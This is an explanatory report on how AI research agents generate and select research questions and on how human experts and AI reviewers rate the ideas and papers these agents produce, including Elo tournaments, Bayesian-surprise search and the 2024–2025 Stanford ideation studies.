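# Can AI agents judge the theoretical significance and policy relevance of their own research questions?

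## What it means for an AI to choose a research question

A research agent is a language model that uses tools, such as web search and a programming environment, to carry out the steps of research by itself. The better ones can now choose a question, run the analysis and write the paper without human intervention. This doesn't show that they can tell a good question from a bad one, which is harder to establish because experienced researchers often disagree about which questions are good.

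A research area is the broad field in which someone looks for a question, such as the safety of drinking water. A research question is what a particular study sets out to find out, such as whether a cheap test strip detects lead as reliably as a laboratory does. A research idea is a question together with a proposed way of answering it. People who test machine judgement often have experts rate whole ideas, so a clever method can raise the score of a dull question.

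Producing a study used to be the expensive part of research. *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) puts the cost of a complete machine-written paper at about $15. In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) tested the same system independently and thought its papers fairly poor. Each manuscript cost them about $6 and took three and a half hours of human work. The number of papers has since grown. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes one automated system that produced 166 complete papers on 67 topics, but cautions that a complete paper need not be a strong one. The preprint server arXiv received a record 40,363 submissions in September 2026 and, from 1 October, limited each submitter to two new papers a month. Contaldi (2026), who documents the surge, had an AI agent collect and analyse the data and write the first draft.

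*The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) treats producing research and establishing its value as distinct activities that can become easier at different speeds. *AI-Augmented Research* (2026) models the case where writing becomes easy first. In its model, a reader can ignore a paper, spend effort checking it or trust it unchecked, and the share of papers that anyone checks approaches zero as the effort of writing does. An author can then write up a badly chosen question with very little effort, but everyone else must spend time to notice the problem. Easier analysis may also pull attention towards whatever computers handle easily. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) warns that, if it does, people who work on socially important problems with little data will be at a disadvantage.

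### Three decisions

"Autonomous research" can mean several things, depending on which decisions a machine makes. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) separates three: fixing the research area, formulating and choosing the question, and picking the results to show. In the drinking-water case, a city council might ask for work on water safety. Someone then writes twenty candidate questions and keeps the one about test strips. Finally, someone runs the study several times and publishes the best of the resulting papers. A machine could make any of these decisions while people make the others.

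In the first end-to-end systems, people chose the research area and selected the results. The AI Scientist generates ideas within a subfield of machine learning that the user names (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026, *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*). *Kosmos* (2025) describes a system for data-driven discovery that starts from an objective and a dataset that a person supplies. In the best-known demonstration, a team submitted three machine-written papers to a workshop at a machine learning conference. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team supplied the workshop's theme, picked three of the roughly forty ideas the system generated, ran each several times and submitted the best manuscript for each.

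Fujimura counts two human decisions in such demonstrations, the choice of area and the choice of outputs. In the workshop case that count looks too low, because picking three ideas out of forty is already a large part of choosing the question. The team compares its role to deciding which experiments to fund, and stresses that nobody edited the ideas or the text. That's a reasonable defence if the issue is who wrote the papers, but not if it is the system's judgement. Suppose a system generates forty questions, two of them good, and can't tell which. If a person with a good eye picks those two, the system will appear from the published record to ask only good questions. To learn anything about its judgement, one would have to see what it did with the other thirty-eight. Fujimura's system comes closer to allowing this, because a person sets the area in a sentence or two, the agent chooses the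 question, and Fujimura reports every run in the evaluation.

People may continue to choose research areas even if machines become good at choosing them. Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, expect humans to keep setting the main directions and allocating resources, because those decisions also depend on ethics and on what a society wants.

### What makes a question worth asking

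Three properties of a research question matter most in this report. Novelty is how much a question or idea differs from what others have already asked or done. Theoretical significance is how much the answer would change a field's understanding, whatever its practical use. Policy relevance is how much the answer could improve a decision that a public body or practitioner can make.

A research question can be new, theoretically significant or relevant to policy without being all three. Quite possibly nobody has ever asked whether dental practices in Lyon have odd street numbers more often than even ones, and nobody needs to know. Whether the proton decays is significant for theory. Several theories that unify the forces of nature predict that it does, over times far longer than the age of the universe, and a confirmed decay would change the foundations of particle physics, but no ministry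 or hospital would do anything differently. Finding out which of a city's water pipes are still made of lead is relevant to policy, because the water company has to decide which streets to dig up first and children's health depends on the decision, but no chemist would learn anything from the answer. Whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment bears on a choice that governments regularly face and on how economists think labour markets work, but the question is hardly new.

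Novelty looks like the easiest of the three to compute. Krenn and Champion list several measures in use. One is the number of bits needed to describe a new item under the current model. Another is the absence of a link between two concepts in a knowledge graph, a map of concepts and their connections. Krenn and Champion think such measures capture only a small part of what scientists mean by novelty. The Lyon question would probably score well on the knowledge-graph measure, since few papers connect dentistry with odd numbers.

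For significance, two measures of surprise that Krenn and Champion discuss are a better guide. Shannon's surprisal, $-\log_2 p(x)$, measures how improbable an observation $x$ was. Bayesian surprise measures how far the observation moves someone's beliefs about the competing hypotheses $h$:

$$\sum_h P(h\mid x)\,\log_2\frac{P(h\mid x)}{P(h)}$$

An answer matters to a field to the extent that it changes what its researchers believe. Theoretical significance is therefore closer to Bayesian surprise, which measures change in belief, than to surprisal, which measures improbability. Any particular sequence of 100 fair coin tosses has a probability of $2^{-100}$, so its surprisal is 100 bits. But its Bayesian surprise is zero for someone who was already certain the coin was fair, because the sequence doesn't change what they believe about the coin.

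A question can also be significant because its answer would help people understand a phenomenon, even if it changes no prediction. Krenn and Champion imagine an oracle that correctly predicts the result of every particle physics experiment and every chemical reaction. Scientists would still want to know how it reached its predictions. Krenn and Champion take their account of understanding from the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks, who hold that people understand a phenomenon when they have a theory whose characteristic consequences they can recognise without doing the exact calculation.

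Policy relevance allows a more mechanical test. In Fujimura's system, the agent must state which decision each possible answer to a candidate question would change, and in which direction. If it can't, it must discard the question. The question about lead pipes passes because finding lead means digging there first, while finding copper means leaving the pipe alone. The question about the proton fails because the agent can't name a decision that the answer would change. The test also requires a real decision-maker who still has a choice to make, since even an excellent forecast can't improve a vote that has already taken place.

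Research taste is the ability to pick problems and approaches that prove worthwhile, but researchers differ on what it covers. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) includes the choice of what to read. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), following the mathematician Richard Hamming, defines taste as judgement that people exercise before they know how things turn out. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) counts picking interesting problems as part of taste but measures only the experimental part. The model receives a fixed problem, designs experiments and interprets the results, while a separate agent does the programming so that coding skill doesn't affect the score. A model could therefore score very well on this test without being able to choose a good problem.

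### Why there is no answer key

Software can test a program or check a formal proof line by line, but no comparable check exists for the worth of a research question. A question's value may take years to show, and the questions that people passed over leave no results to compare it with. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) covers an especially difficult case, AI safety research, where a study may concern the dangers of systems that nobody has built yet. Anyone who wants to score a machine's judgement therefore needs a substitute for a question's true worth, and four are in common use.

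One standard for judging a model's choice of research question is expert opinion. Baig, Joren and Benton ask experienced safety researchers to score research proposals, then test whether a model prefers the same ones. But experts disagree with each other, so a model that agrees with one will often contradict another. Baig and colleagues acknowledge that low agreement between raters is a central difficulty in collecting these preferences.

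The value of research can be estimated without asking anyone to judge it by using proxy labels, measurable stand-ins such as a paper's later citations or the journal or conference that accepted it. *TastyBench*, for example, uses citation velocity, the rate at which a paper gathers citations. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, object that such numbers reflect the visibility of authors and laboratories and the prestige of venues more than the quality of the work. The complaint is older than language models. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) traces the case against counting papers to the San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment and the Leiden Manifesto, which call for judging the content of the work instead. Zhong and colleagues compare a model's proposals with the papers that a research community went on to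 publish, which, on its own, counts a good question as a miss if nobody took it up.

One can also carry out the study and look at the result. In Kanke, a separate agent attempts every experiment that the models propose, including the ones they ranked last. This replaces opinion with an outcome, but the outcome only shows whether an approach worked. A study can succeed even when its question didn't deserve an answer, as with an accurate count of Lyon's odd-numbered dentists.

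The cheapest substitute for an expert judge is another language model, which can score, compare or rank thousands of ideas or papers in the time an expert needs for a handful. But it may share the blind spots of the model whose work it judges. *AI-Augmented Research* argues that papers written with the same AI share errors, and that an AI reviewer which favours papers agreeing with its own answer will filter out dissenting papers that might have corrected it. A related fault is self-preference, an AI judge's tendency to favour text or ideas produced by itself or similar models.

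### Reading the numbers

Blind review can protect machine-written papers from biased reviewers by hiding who wrote them, as long as the prose doesn't reveal it. The workshop that received the three AI Scientist papers had 43 submissions, and its reviewers knew that some might be machine-written but not which. A reviewer who wanted to take a point off every machine-written paper could do so with names attached, but without them a random guess would pick one of the three only 7% of the time.

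Pairwise agreement is the share of pairs in which two judges prefer the same item. Suppose one judge scores proposals A, B and C as 4, 2 and 3, and another scores them 5, 3 and 2. Both put A above B and A above C, but they disagree about B and C, so their agreement is two out of three, or 67%. Guessing gives 50% on average, but it can easily score higher when there are few pairs. A coin would match the first judge on at least two of these three pairs half the time, but it would match on 60 or more of a hundred separate pairs only about 3% of the time. Trehan and Chopra show each pair to a model twice, in both orders, and credit it only if it picks the authors' preferred option both times, so guessing would score only 25% on average.

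Cohen's d, an effect size, expresses the difference between two group averages in standard deviations:

$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_2}{s}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of scores within the groups. If machine-generated ideas average 5.6 on a ten-point scale, human ideas average 5.0, and $s$ is 1.2, then $d$ is 0.5. Dividing by the spread makes it possible to compare a study that used a ten-point scale with one that used a five-point scale. By convention 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one, but "medium" still leaves a lot of overlap. If the scores follow a bell curve, a $d$ of 0.5 means that a randomly chosen idea from the better group beats a randomly chosen idea from the other about 64% of the time.

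## How an agent generates and selects a question

Most research agents arrive at a question in roughly the same way. They read, write down many candidates, remove duplicates, check the rest against published work, score or compare what is left, and keep the best. Scoring and comparing get most of the attention, but an agent can only choose among the questions that remain after the earlier steps.

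### From reading to a shortlist

Suppose again that a city council asks for work on drinking water. In the reading step, the agent takes the council's request, perhaps with a few papers, and produces notes on what researchers know. *AI-Researcher* (Tang, Xia and colleagues) describes a system that starts from 10 to 15 reference papers, finds at least five related code repositories and fetches the papers behind them. The system filters the repositories partly by popularity and citations, so it tends to read work that is already well known. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's AI co-scientist, which relies on open-access literature. The paper warns that the system can miss earlier work behind paywalls and has access to few negative results. An agent like this might propose a study of lead test strips because it doesn't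 know that three water companies have already tried and abandoned them.

The agent then uses the notes to generate a list of candidate questions. *The AI Scientist* keeps an archive of ideas, which it shows to a language model when asking for new ones. Each entry has a description, an experiment plan, and the model's own scores for the idea's interestingness, novelty and feasibility. The first version starts from a small working experiment that a person supplies as code, and its ideas are variations on that experiment or on one another. A later version doesn't use starting code and writes proposals that resemble paper abstracts, but Yamada and colleagues still list "naive or underdeveloped ideas" among its common failures. Co-Scientist uses more varied methods, including simulating a debate among experts and looking for assumptions that would lead to a discovery if they were true.

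Long lists contain the same idea in different words, so the next step should reduce the list to one copy of each idea. *AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) groups hypotheses by the similarity of their wording, asks a model several times whether two of them are equivalent, and merges them if more than 70% of the answers are yes. Human annotators agreed with 91% of a sample of merged pairs, but the sample included no unmerged pairs, so it doesn't show how many duplicates the program missed. The program also removes duplicates only at the end, after the agent has spent time testing them.

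The check against prior work should let through only unpublished ideas. The AI Scientist runs up to ten rounds of queries on Semantic Scholar, a search engine for papers, and discards ideas too similar to papers it finds. Gottweis and colleagues found that giving Co-Scientist's reviewing agent a search tool lowered its novelty rating for already published ideas from 6.14 to 2.38 out of 10.

Even when given the right papers, these checks can fail badly in the other direction. In *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested seven checks, running all but one with the same language model. They disguised 95 published papers as 380 new proposals and gave each check a short list of papers that included the original, then repeated the test without the original. They also collected 400 machine-generated ideas, each containing at least one contribution that researchers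 later published. A good check would reject the disguised copies and pass everything else.

The AI Scientist's check rejected all 380 copies, but it also rejected 91 of them after the original was removed, and 52% of the ideas that researchers later carried out. A filter from an idea generator by Si and colleagues also rejected every copy, but it rejected nearly everything, including 96% of the ideas later carried out, which a count of the copies alone would not have shown. The best existing check, from a system called CoI-Agent, rejected 368 copies and only 3.8% of the ideas later carried out, so a check can catch most copies without rejecting many of those ideas. The test covers only AI research, and it gave each check a fixed list of papers, so it provides little evidence of how well the checks search.

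### Scores on a rubric

The simplest way to choose from the shortlist is to have a model score each candidate against written criteria and keep the highest scorer. Tang and colleagues' system generates five research directions, judges them on novelty, technical soundness and "transformative potential", and develops the top one into a proposal. Scoring takes one judgement per candidate, and if the model has to give reasons, people can read them afterwards.

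A score of 7 has no fixed meaning. If a model gives every question an 8, its scores can't be used to choose between them. If it scores one list higher than another of similar quality, it can pick the wrong question when the lists are combined. Less original ideas can even score higher than more original ones. ResearchAgent, one of the systems that Liu and colleagues examined, rates originality from 1 to 5. Liu and colleagues set the pass mark themselves, at 4. About 11% of the disguised copies passed, compared with 1.5% of the ideas that researchers later carried out.

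Another drawback of adding up points is that a high score on one criterion can make up for a low score on another. The question about odd-numbered dental practices in Lyon could get a fairly high total from novelty alone.

### Tournaments

The system in *EvoScientist* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a tournament to choose between ideas. It compares them in pairs on novelty, feasibility, relevance and clarity, and expands the winner into a full proposal. The paper's stated reason for using a tournament is that a judge who can't say whether a question deserves a 6 or a 7 may still be able to say which of two questions is better. Pairwise comparisons can produce a stable ranking from noisy judgements without a calibrated scale.

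Many of these tournaments use Elo, the rating system from chess. Every idea has a rating, and the gap between two ratings predicts how often the higher one should win. In the form that *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (2019) uses, the expected score of idea $i$ against idea $j$ is

$$E_i = \frac{1}{1+10^{(r_j-r_i)/400}}$$

and after the match its rating changes to

$$r_i \leftarrow r_i + K(S_i - E_i)$$

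where $S_i$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and $K$ limits how far one match can move a rating. Suppose the question about test strips enters at 1200, the rating that Co-Scientist gives every new hypothesis, and meets a question about which streets to dig up first, rated 1300. The newcomer's expected score is $1/(1+10^{0.25})$, or 0.36. Let $K$ be 32, as in *RoboPhD* (2026), which uses Elo to rank competing programs. If the newcomer wins, it gains $32 \times 0.64$, about 20 points, and the two ratings become 1220 and 1280. If the favourite wins, only about 12 points change hands, because everyone expected that result.

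An Elo rating doesn't record how much evidence lies behind it. An idea at 1220 may have played one match or fifty. Elo ratings also depend on the order of the matches, as *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* (2025) points out. TrueSkill, which Herbrich, Minka and Graepel, in *TrueSkill(TM)*, developed for online games, deals with the first problem by giving each competitor a bell curve instead of a single number. The mean $\mu$ is the best guess at its strength and the standard deviation $\sigma$ is the uncertainty. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the update for a winner $i$ over a loser $j$ as

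$$\mu_i \leftarrow \mu_i + \frac{\sigma_i^2}{c}\,v\!\left(\frac{\mu_i-\mu_j}{c}\right), \qquad c=\sqrt{2\beta^2+\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2}$$

Here $\beta$ stands for the luck in a single match, and $v$ is larger when the win was less expected. The winner's own $\sigma_i^2$ multiplies the step, so a win raises an uncertain rating much more than a well-tested one. If two new ideas both start at $\mu = 25$ and $\sigma = 8.3$, with $\beta$ at 4.5, one match moves the winner to about 29 and the loser to about 21, and lowers $\sigma$ to 7.2 for both. An agent can then use its next comparisons on the ideas whose $\sigma$ is still large. But $\sigma$ only measures uncertainty about what the judge prefers, so if the judge has bad taste, more matches will make the ratings reflect that taste more precisely.

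Co-Scientist organizes its search around an Elo tournament. A scientist writes a research goal, one agent generates hypotheses, and another reviews them, first from memory and then with a literature search. A ranking agent then pairs hypotheses for comparison, favoring similar pairs and prioritizing new and highly rated hypotheses. The model picks winners among the top-rated hypotheses by simulating a debate of several turns, and among the rest by making a single comparison. Another agent writes improved versions of the leading hypotheses. These join the tournament alongside the originals, so a bad revision can't replace a good hypothesis.

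Gottweis and colleagues ran this on 203 research goals, and the ratings of the best hypotheses kept rising with computing time. The system's own judge produces these ratings, and Gottweis and colleagues state that the ratings are not independent ground truth. The rise therefore shows that the same model rated later hypotheses above earlier ones, but it does not establish that the later ones were better.

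In a small outside check, human experts ranked Co-Scientist's output against that of three ordinary language models on 11 goals, from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but that is only slightly better than the 2.5 expected from random ranking. The experts rated the novelty of its hypotheses at 3.64 out of 5 and their impact at 3.09. These tests used Gemini 2.0, and Google has since released much stronger models.

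Co-Scientist's laboratory results are more impressive, but people did part of the choosing. For acute myeloid leukaemia, oncologists picked five of 30 top-ranked drug candidates, and three inhibited leukaemia cells in the dish. In a harder round, which excluded drugs with any earlier preclinical evidence for the disease, experts picked three top candidates and one worked. Scientists had also chosen the question in advance. In the best-known case, they asked how a family of mobile genetic elements comes to exist in many species of bacteria, and the system's top-ranked answer matched a discovery that the team had made but not yet published. Finding the right answer to a question that someone else chose is remarkable, but it isn't evidence that the system can judge which questions are worth answering.

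The result of a tournament also depends on the question the judge has to answer. *EvoSci* (2026) tells the judge in its prompt that a top AI conference accepted one of the two ideas and rejected the other, and the judge's pick gets a point. After five rounds, the idea with the most points wins. This selects for ideas that look acceptable to a conference. Because the judge only compares ideas with each other, one will finish first even if they are all dull.

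### Computed surprise

Agarwal and colleagues, several of them at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), think that "interesting" is too vague for a machine to optimise, because human scientists disagree so much about what is interesting. AutoDiscovery instead looks for results with high Bayesian surprise, meaning results that shift a model's belief in a hypothesis a lot. It receives a dataset but no question, proposes a hypothesis, writes code to test it and calculates the surprise.

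To measure belief, the program asks the model $n$ times whether the hypothesis is true, before and after showing it the result. It turns the answers into beta distributions, which are curves over the possible probabilities from 0 to 1. If the model answers "true" $k_1$ times before and $k_2$ times after, the two curves are

$$\text{Beta}(1+k_1,\;1+n-k_1) \quad\text{and}\quad \text{Beta}(1+k_1+k_2,\;1+2n-k_1-k_2)$$

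Suppose the hypothesis is that newer houses have less lead in their water. The model outputs "true" 8 times out of 10 before seeing the data and once out of 10 afterward. Its average belief falls from 0.75 to 0.45, a Bayesian surprise of about 3.5 bits. The program counts this as a discovery because the belief crossed 0.5. If the number of "true" answers had instead risen from 6 to 10, the average belief would have risen from 0.58 to 0.77 without crossing 0.5, and the program would not have counted the result as a discovery. The method therefore ignores a study that turns a hunch into near-certainty, even though a field or a ministry often needs that kind of study.

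The search treats hypotheses as branches of a tree. It returns to branches that have produced surprises and gives a bonus to those it has rarely visited. With a budget of 500 hypotheses on each of 21 datasets, it found 5 to 29% more surprises than other search methods did.

Agarwal and colleagues showed 1,620 hypotheses to people with master's degrees or doctorates in technical fields, to test whether results classed as surprising for the model also surprised people. When Bayesian surprise, which is computed from the change in the model's belief, guided the search, 67% of those results also surprised the annotators. The figure was 11% when the search relied on asking the model whether a hypothesis was surprising. But the surprise-driven search apparently didn't find more worthwhile results, since the annotators' ratings for interest and usefulness hardly differed between methods. Its results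 averaged 0.73 for interest and 0.79 for usefulness, compared with 0.74 and 0.78 for a search that asked the model what was interesting.

In September 2026, Ai2's *Teaching future scientists to interrogate AI tools for scientific discovery* reported on ten student teams at the University of Washington that had used the tool. For one team, it suggested that routine tests of a battery's health may wear the battery out, though the evidence so far is a correlation. Another team gave it 24,000 simulated nuclear reactor configurations, and about half the hypotheses it generated were illogical. From real reactor measurements, it produced about 15 leads that seemed worth investigating. Ai2 cautions that a surprising result isn't necessarily important.

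Another problem is that the program can compute surprise only after it has run the test. That's fine when a test means a few lines of code on an existing dataset, but someone deciding whether to start a five-year clinical trial needs a judgement beforehand.

### A complete example

Fujimura combines several of these steps in a written procedure of about 2,400 words, which an ordinary coding agent follows. The agent first writes down the three questions that come to mind most readily. It may still choose one of these, but none can score above 2 out of 5 for non-obviousness. Then it lists at least six technologies that first became possible around 2024 or later, describes what each makes possible without naming it, and looks for people outside computer science who can now make a judgement they couldn't make before. From this it writes at least twelve more questions. No more than a third of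 these may come from any one technology or field.

Each question then faces six checks:

1. Could someone do the study just as well without the new technology?
2. Has anyone already applied this technology, or an existing method, to the same problem?
3. Does the main result follow from definitions, or from the way the data came about?
4. Can public records confirm any judgements that an AI makes in the study?
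5. Can the agent actually use the technology, or its published output?
6. Which decision would each possible answer change, and in which direction?

A question that fails any of the first four checks must be revised or discarded, and one that fails either of the last two must be discarded. The checks reflect a particular view of what makes a question good. The question about test strips would fail the first check because comparing a strip with a laboratory doesn't require any technology from 2024, even though the answer might matter a great deal to the council.

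The agent searches for prior work on its top five candidates, briefly tries out the top three, and scores every candidate on seven axes: impact, novelty, non-obviousness, generality, unpredictability, feasibility and strength of verification. It then sends the top five, without the scores, to a different model for one round of criticism. The agent selects the candidate with the highest total on the first five axes, and must narrow and re-score any candidate that scores 2 or less on feasibility. All these checks and scores are the agent's own judgements, and nothing enforces them.

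Fujimura arrived at this procedure over 13 development runs. In the first, the instructions gave no field or procedure. The agent listed two candidate questions, picked a classical probability problem and finished in 12 minutes, though it had three hours. When the instructions set the field to computer science, it studied topics such as caches and document retrieval. In one of these runs, 7 of 15 candidates concerned storage, compression and similar topics, apparently because the instructions limited the run's storage. When the instructions named future research agents as the readers, one model wrote mostly about language models and research practice.

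The biggest shift came when Fujimura removed the field and added a sentence suggesting research on societal problems with open data. In the next run, 14 of 15 candidates concerned societal problems, and the topic of the chosen study changed from caches to pollutants in drinking water. The added sentence may not explain the whole shift, because in the same revision Fujimura also changed the intended readers and told the agent not to take topics from its resource limits. Fujimura never tried removing the field without adding the sentence, and the model sometimes changed during the series. These are observations, not controlled comparisons, although a jump to 14 of 15 is hard to attribute to chance.

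Five further runs used an English version of the procedure, with a new technology applied to a societal problem as the research area. The agent chose these questions:

| Run | Question | What the final paper found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (pilot) | Can yearly satellite data screen for one-year changes in US tree cover? | The corrections under test didn't consistently help |
| 2 | How tightly do published forecasts bound the chance that several places pass a temperature threshold together? | Forecasts for single places leave wide bounds, and adding forecasts for pairs nearly settles the matter |
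| 3 | How should surveyors re-sample places to track Swiss crop diversity? | Revisiting the same places cut errors, but predicting no change did better still |
| 4 | Does the choice of training points help a map recover small wetlands? | It did in the planned test, but the gain didn't carry over reliably between projects |
| 5 | Do satellite data help to match wetlands with similar water regimes? | Not established, since scrambled data gave similar changes |

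The agent wrote 77 candidate questions across nine fields, including health, energy and cultural heritage. Most failed the checks, for example because the agent couldn't download a model or there was no public data to test against. Four of the five selected questions used the same kind of satellite data. Few well-documented resources meet the requirement for a recent technology with open outputs and public ground truth.

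The critic made 119 points over the five runs, and the agent adopted 89 of them at least in part. The critique improved the studies. In the third run, for example, the agent switched its reference data from a computer-classified map to farmers' own declarations, because the map's errors would have contaminated both sides of the comparison. The critique never changed which candidate the agent chose, but this is only weak evidence that the agent chose well, because the procedure forbids it to adopt or reject a candidate based on the critic's rankings. The critic could change the choice only indirectly, by giving the agent reasons to re-score the candidates.

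Two AI reviewers from other model families, Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder, then read each final paper twice. They gave average marks of 3.0 and 2.2 out of 5 for novelty and 2.6 and 2.0 for generality, compared with 4.4 and 3.8 for correctness. The research questions got 3.2 and 3.4. In 19 of the 20 reviews, the reviewer thought the main answer was partly predictable from the design of the study. The third check is meant to catch a similar fault, but the agent had passed all five questions. The agent seems to be much better at carrying out a study than at noticing that its answer is partly predictable.

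No human reviewed the papers, and Fujimura didn't calibrate the AI reviewers against human decisions, so the marks are best read as a comparison between criteria. The pre-registered plan called for five runs after the pilot, but after seeing the results of three of them, Fujimura decided to count the pilot and drop the last run, and reports this as a deviation. The pilot had used the same instructions and models, so the change probably matters less than the small sample of five runs with a single research model.

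The reviewers saw only the five finished papers. Nobody rated the 72 candidates the agent turned down, so the study can't show whether a better question was among them.

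## How experts rate AI ideas before and after the research is done

Only AI reviewers marked the papers in Fujimura's study. Before 2024, most tests of idea generators also used AI reviewers, or a handful of human ones, because it is expensive to have dozens of experts read proposals for studies that may never happen. Three Stanford researchers then paid for such a review, and their result is still the usual point of comparison for later studies.

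### The 2024 comparison

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) compared an AI system's research ideas with those of 49 researchers in natural language processing, the part of computer science that deals with human language. All the ideas had to concern prompting, which means finding better ways to instruct a language model. Each researcher picked one of seven topics, such as social bias, factual accuracy or computer code, and wrote one idea, and the AI system supplied an idea on the same topic. Seventy-nine people, including 24 of the writers, reviewed the ideas. Matching the topics kept reviewers from simply preferring one side's topics, but it also meant that the study didn't test anyone's choice of research area.

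The writers had ten days and spent five and a half hours on average. They received $300 each, and the five with the best-rated ideas got another $1,000. Everyone filled in the same template, with a problem statement, a method, a step-by-step experiment plan and a fallback. A language model then rewrote all the ideas in one style, and the first author checked that the human ideas had kept their content. In a small test, experts who tried to tell the AI ideas from the human ones were right half the time.

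The AI ideas came from a fairly simple system running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each topic it collected up to 120 papers, generated 4,000 short ideas and removed near-duplicates, which left about 200. It then compared proposals in pairs over five rounds, matching those with similar scores and giving a point for each win. To check this ranking method, Si and colleagues had the model compare pairs of accepted and rejected submissions to a machine learning conference, rewritten as proposals. It picked the accepted one 71% of the time. They also made a third set of 49 ideas, which the first author chose by hand from the system's output. Only 17 of these were in the system's top 49.

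The reviewers, who didn't know where an idea came from, scored it from 1 to 10:

| Criterion | Human ideas | AI ideas, ranked by the AI | AI ideas, picked by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

The AI ideas scored higher on novelty, with an effect size of about 0.45, and this result held whether the analysis treated each review, each idea or each reviewer as one data point. They scored slightly lower on feasibility, but that difference could easily be chance. Overall, the ideas that the AI ranked highest did about as well as the human ones. The hand-picked AI ideas did somewhat better, which suggests that the system had generated better ideas than the ones it ranked highest.

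*How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), a survey of such tests, points out that the study compared two selection processes, since the AI sampled widely while each human contributed one idea. The system selected its 49 entries from 28,000 drafts. Of the 49 researchers, 37 came up with their idea on the spot, and on average the researchers placed their entry at about the top 43% of their own past ideas. The study therefore compared the best of a large pool with researchers' ordinary ideas, so it doesn't show that the model had better taste. The comparison is reasonable for someone who wants to use the system, because drafts take little effort to produce, but it gives little evidence of how the model would do against a researcher's best idea.

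The reviewers also agreed with each other only slightly more often than they would have by chance. Si and colleagues split each idea's reviewers in two, used one half to find the top and bottom quarter of ideas, and checked whether the other half sorted them the same way. The two halves agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Agreement by the same measure was 66% and 72% for reviews of full papers at two machine learning conferences.

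The overall scores correlated strongly with excitement (0.85) and novelty (0.73), but only weakly with feasibility (0.10). Reviewers still noticed practical problems in the AI ideas, including vague steps, unsuitable datasets and missing comparisons with existing methods. They found the human ideas better grounded but often incremental.

### Carrying out the ideas

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) followed up by having 43 researchers carry out ideas from the first study. Each chose preferred topics and received a random idea from them, without learning whether a person or the AI had written it. Twenty-four people completed AI ideas and 19 completed human ones. They had three months, worked an average of 103 hours and each wrote a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the core method. Then 58 experts wrote 181 blind reviews of the papers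 and code.

| Criterion | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell by 1.0 to 2.0 points, while the human ideas' scores fell only on the overall rating. The AI ideas fell significantly more on all four criteria and ended below the human ideas on each, but the final human lead isn't statistically significant when each idea counts once. The study is therefore good evidence that the AI ideas lost their advantage, but only weak evidence that the human ideas were better.

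Chance may explain some of the fall in the AI ideas' scores. The AI ideas that people carried out had averaged 6.0 for expected effectiveness, compared with about 5.5 for all AI ideas in the first study, while the human ideas that people carried out had started a little below the average for all human ideas. When ratings are this noisy, a group that starts unusually high will tend to score lower the next time, even if the ideas haven't changed. But chance can't explain the whole fall, because the AI ideas ended at 4.1, which is also well below 5.5. Careless execution doesn't seem to explain it either. People spent fewer hours on the AI ideas (94, against 113 for the human ones), but reviewers gave the two groups identical marks for code quality and nearly identical marks for faithfulness to the original idea.

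Reviewers who saw the results looked at different things from those who saw only the proposals. Almost all of them considered how well the method worked, which the first reviewers could only guess. One AI idea, "Empathetic Cascading Networks", hardly improved on simply prompting a model to be empathetic. Another needed a great deal of computing. Reviewers also found problems that the first reviewers could in principle have spotted. One project measured bias differently from other work on the subject, which made it hard to compare, but nobody had objected to the metrics at the proposal stage.

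A few projects left out something their proposals had promised. One AI idea, which had a model play roles from different cultures, had excited reviewers largely because native speakers would rate the output. The person who carried it out used an AI judge instead to save time and money, and a reviewer then complained that nobody could tell whether the outputs had really improved. The same kind of substitution happened to six AI ideas and no human ones. Excluding those six didn't change the conclusions.

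### How a proposal can hide a weak question

Someone who reads a proposal has to imagine the result, and it's natural to imagine the one the writer hopes for. A reviewer of "Conceptual Pivot Prompting for Bias Mitigation", another AI idea, thought it would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded, but that the field might learn nothing substantial if the method didn't work. This is a serious objection, because only one of the two possible answers would be worth having. The question about lead test strips is better because either answer would be useful. If the strips work, the council can send them to every household, and if they don't, it can avoid buying thousands of useless ones.

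A score for a whole proposal largely reflects how good the research would be if it succeeded, so it easily misses the difference between success and failure. AI systems may make this worse by rarely considering failure. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), a large expert audit of AI-generated research ideas, reports that models seldom propose a null hypothesis, the possibility that an effect doesn't exist.

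Vagueness has a similar effect. If a proposal doesn't say how the system will combine several signals, a generous reader will assume a sensible method, but the person writing the program has to work one out. In the follow-up, one participant found an idea so vague that they had to invent the details of the method, and Si and colleagues dropped the project.

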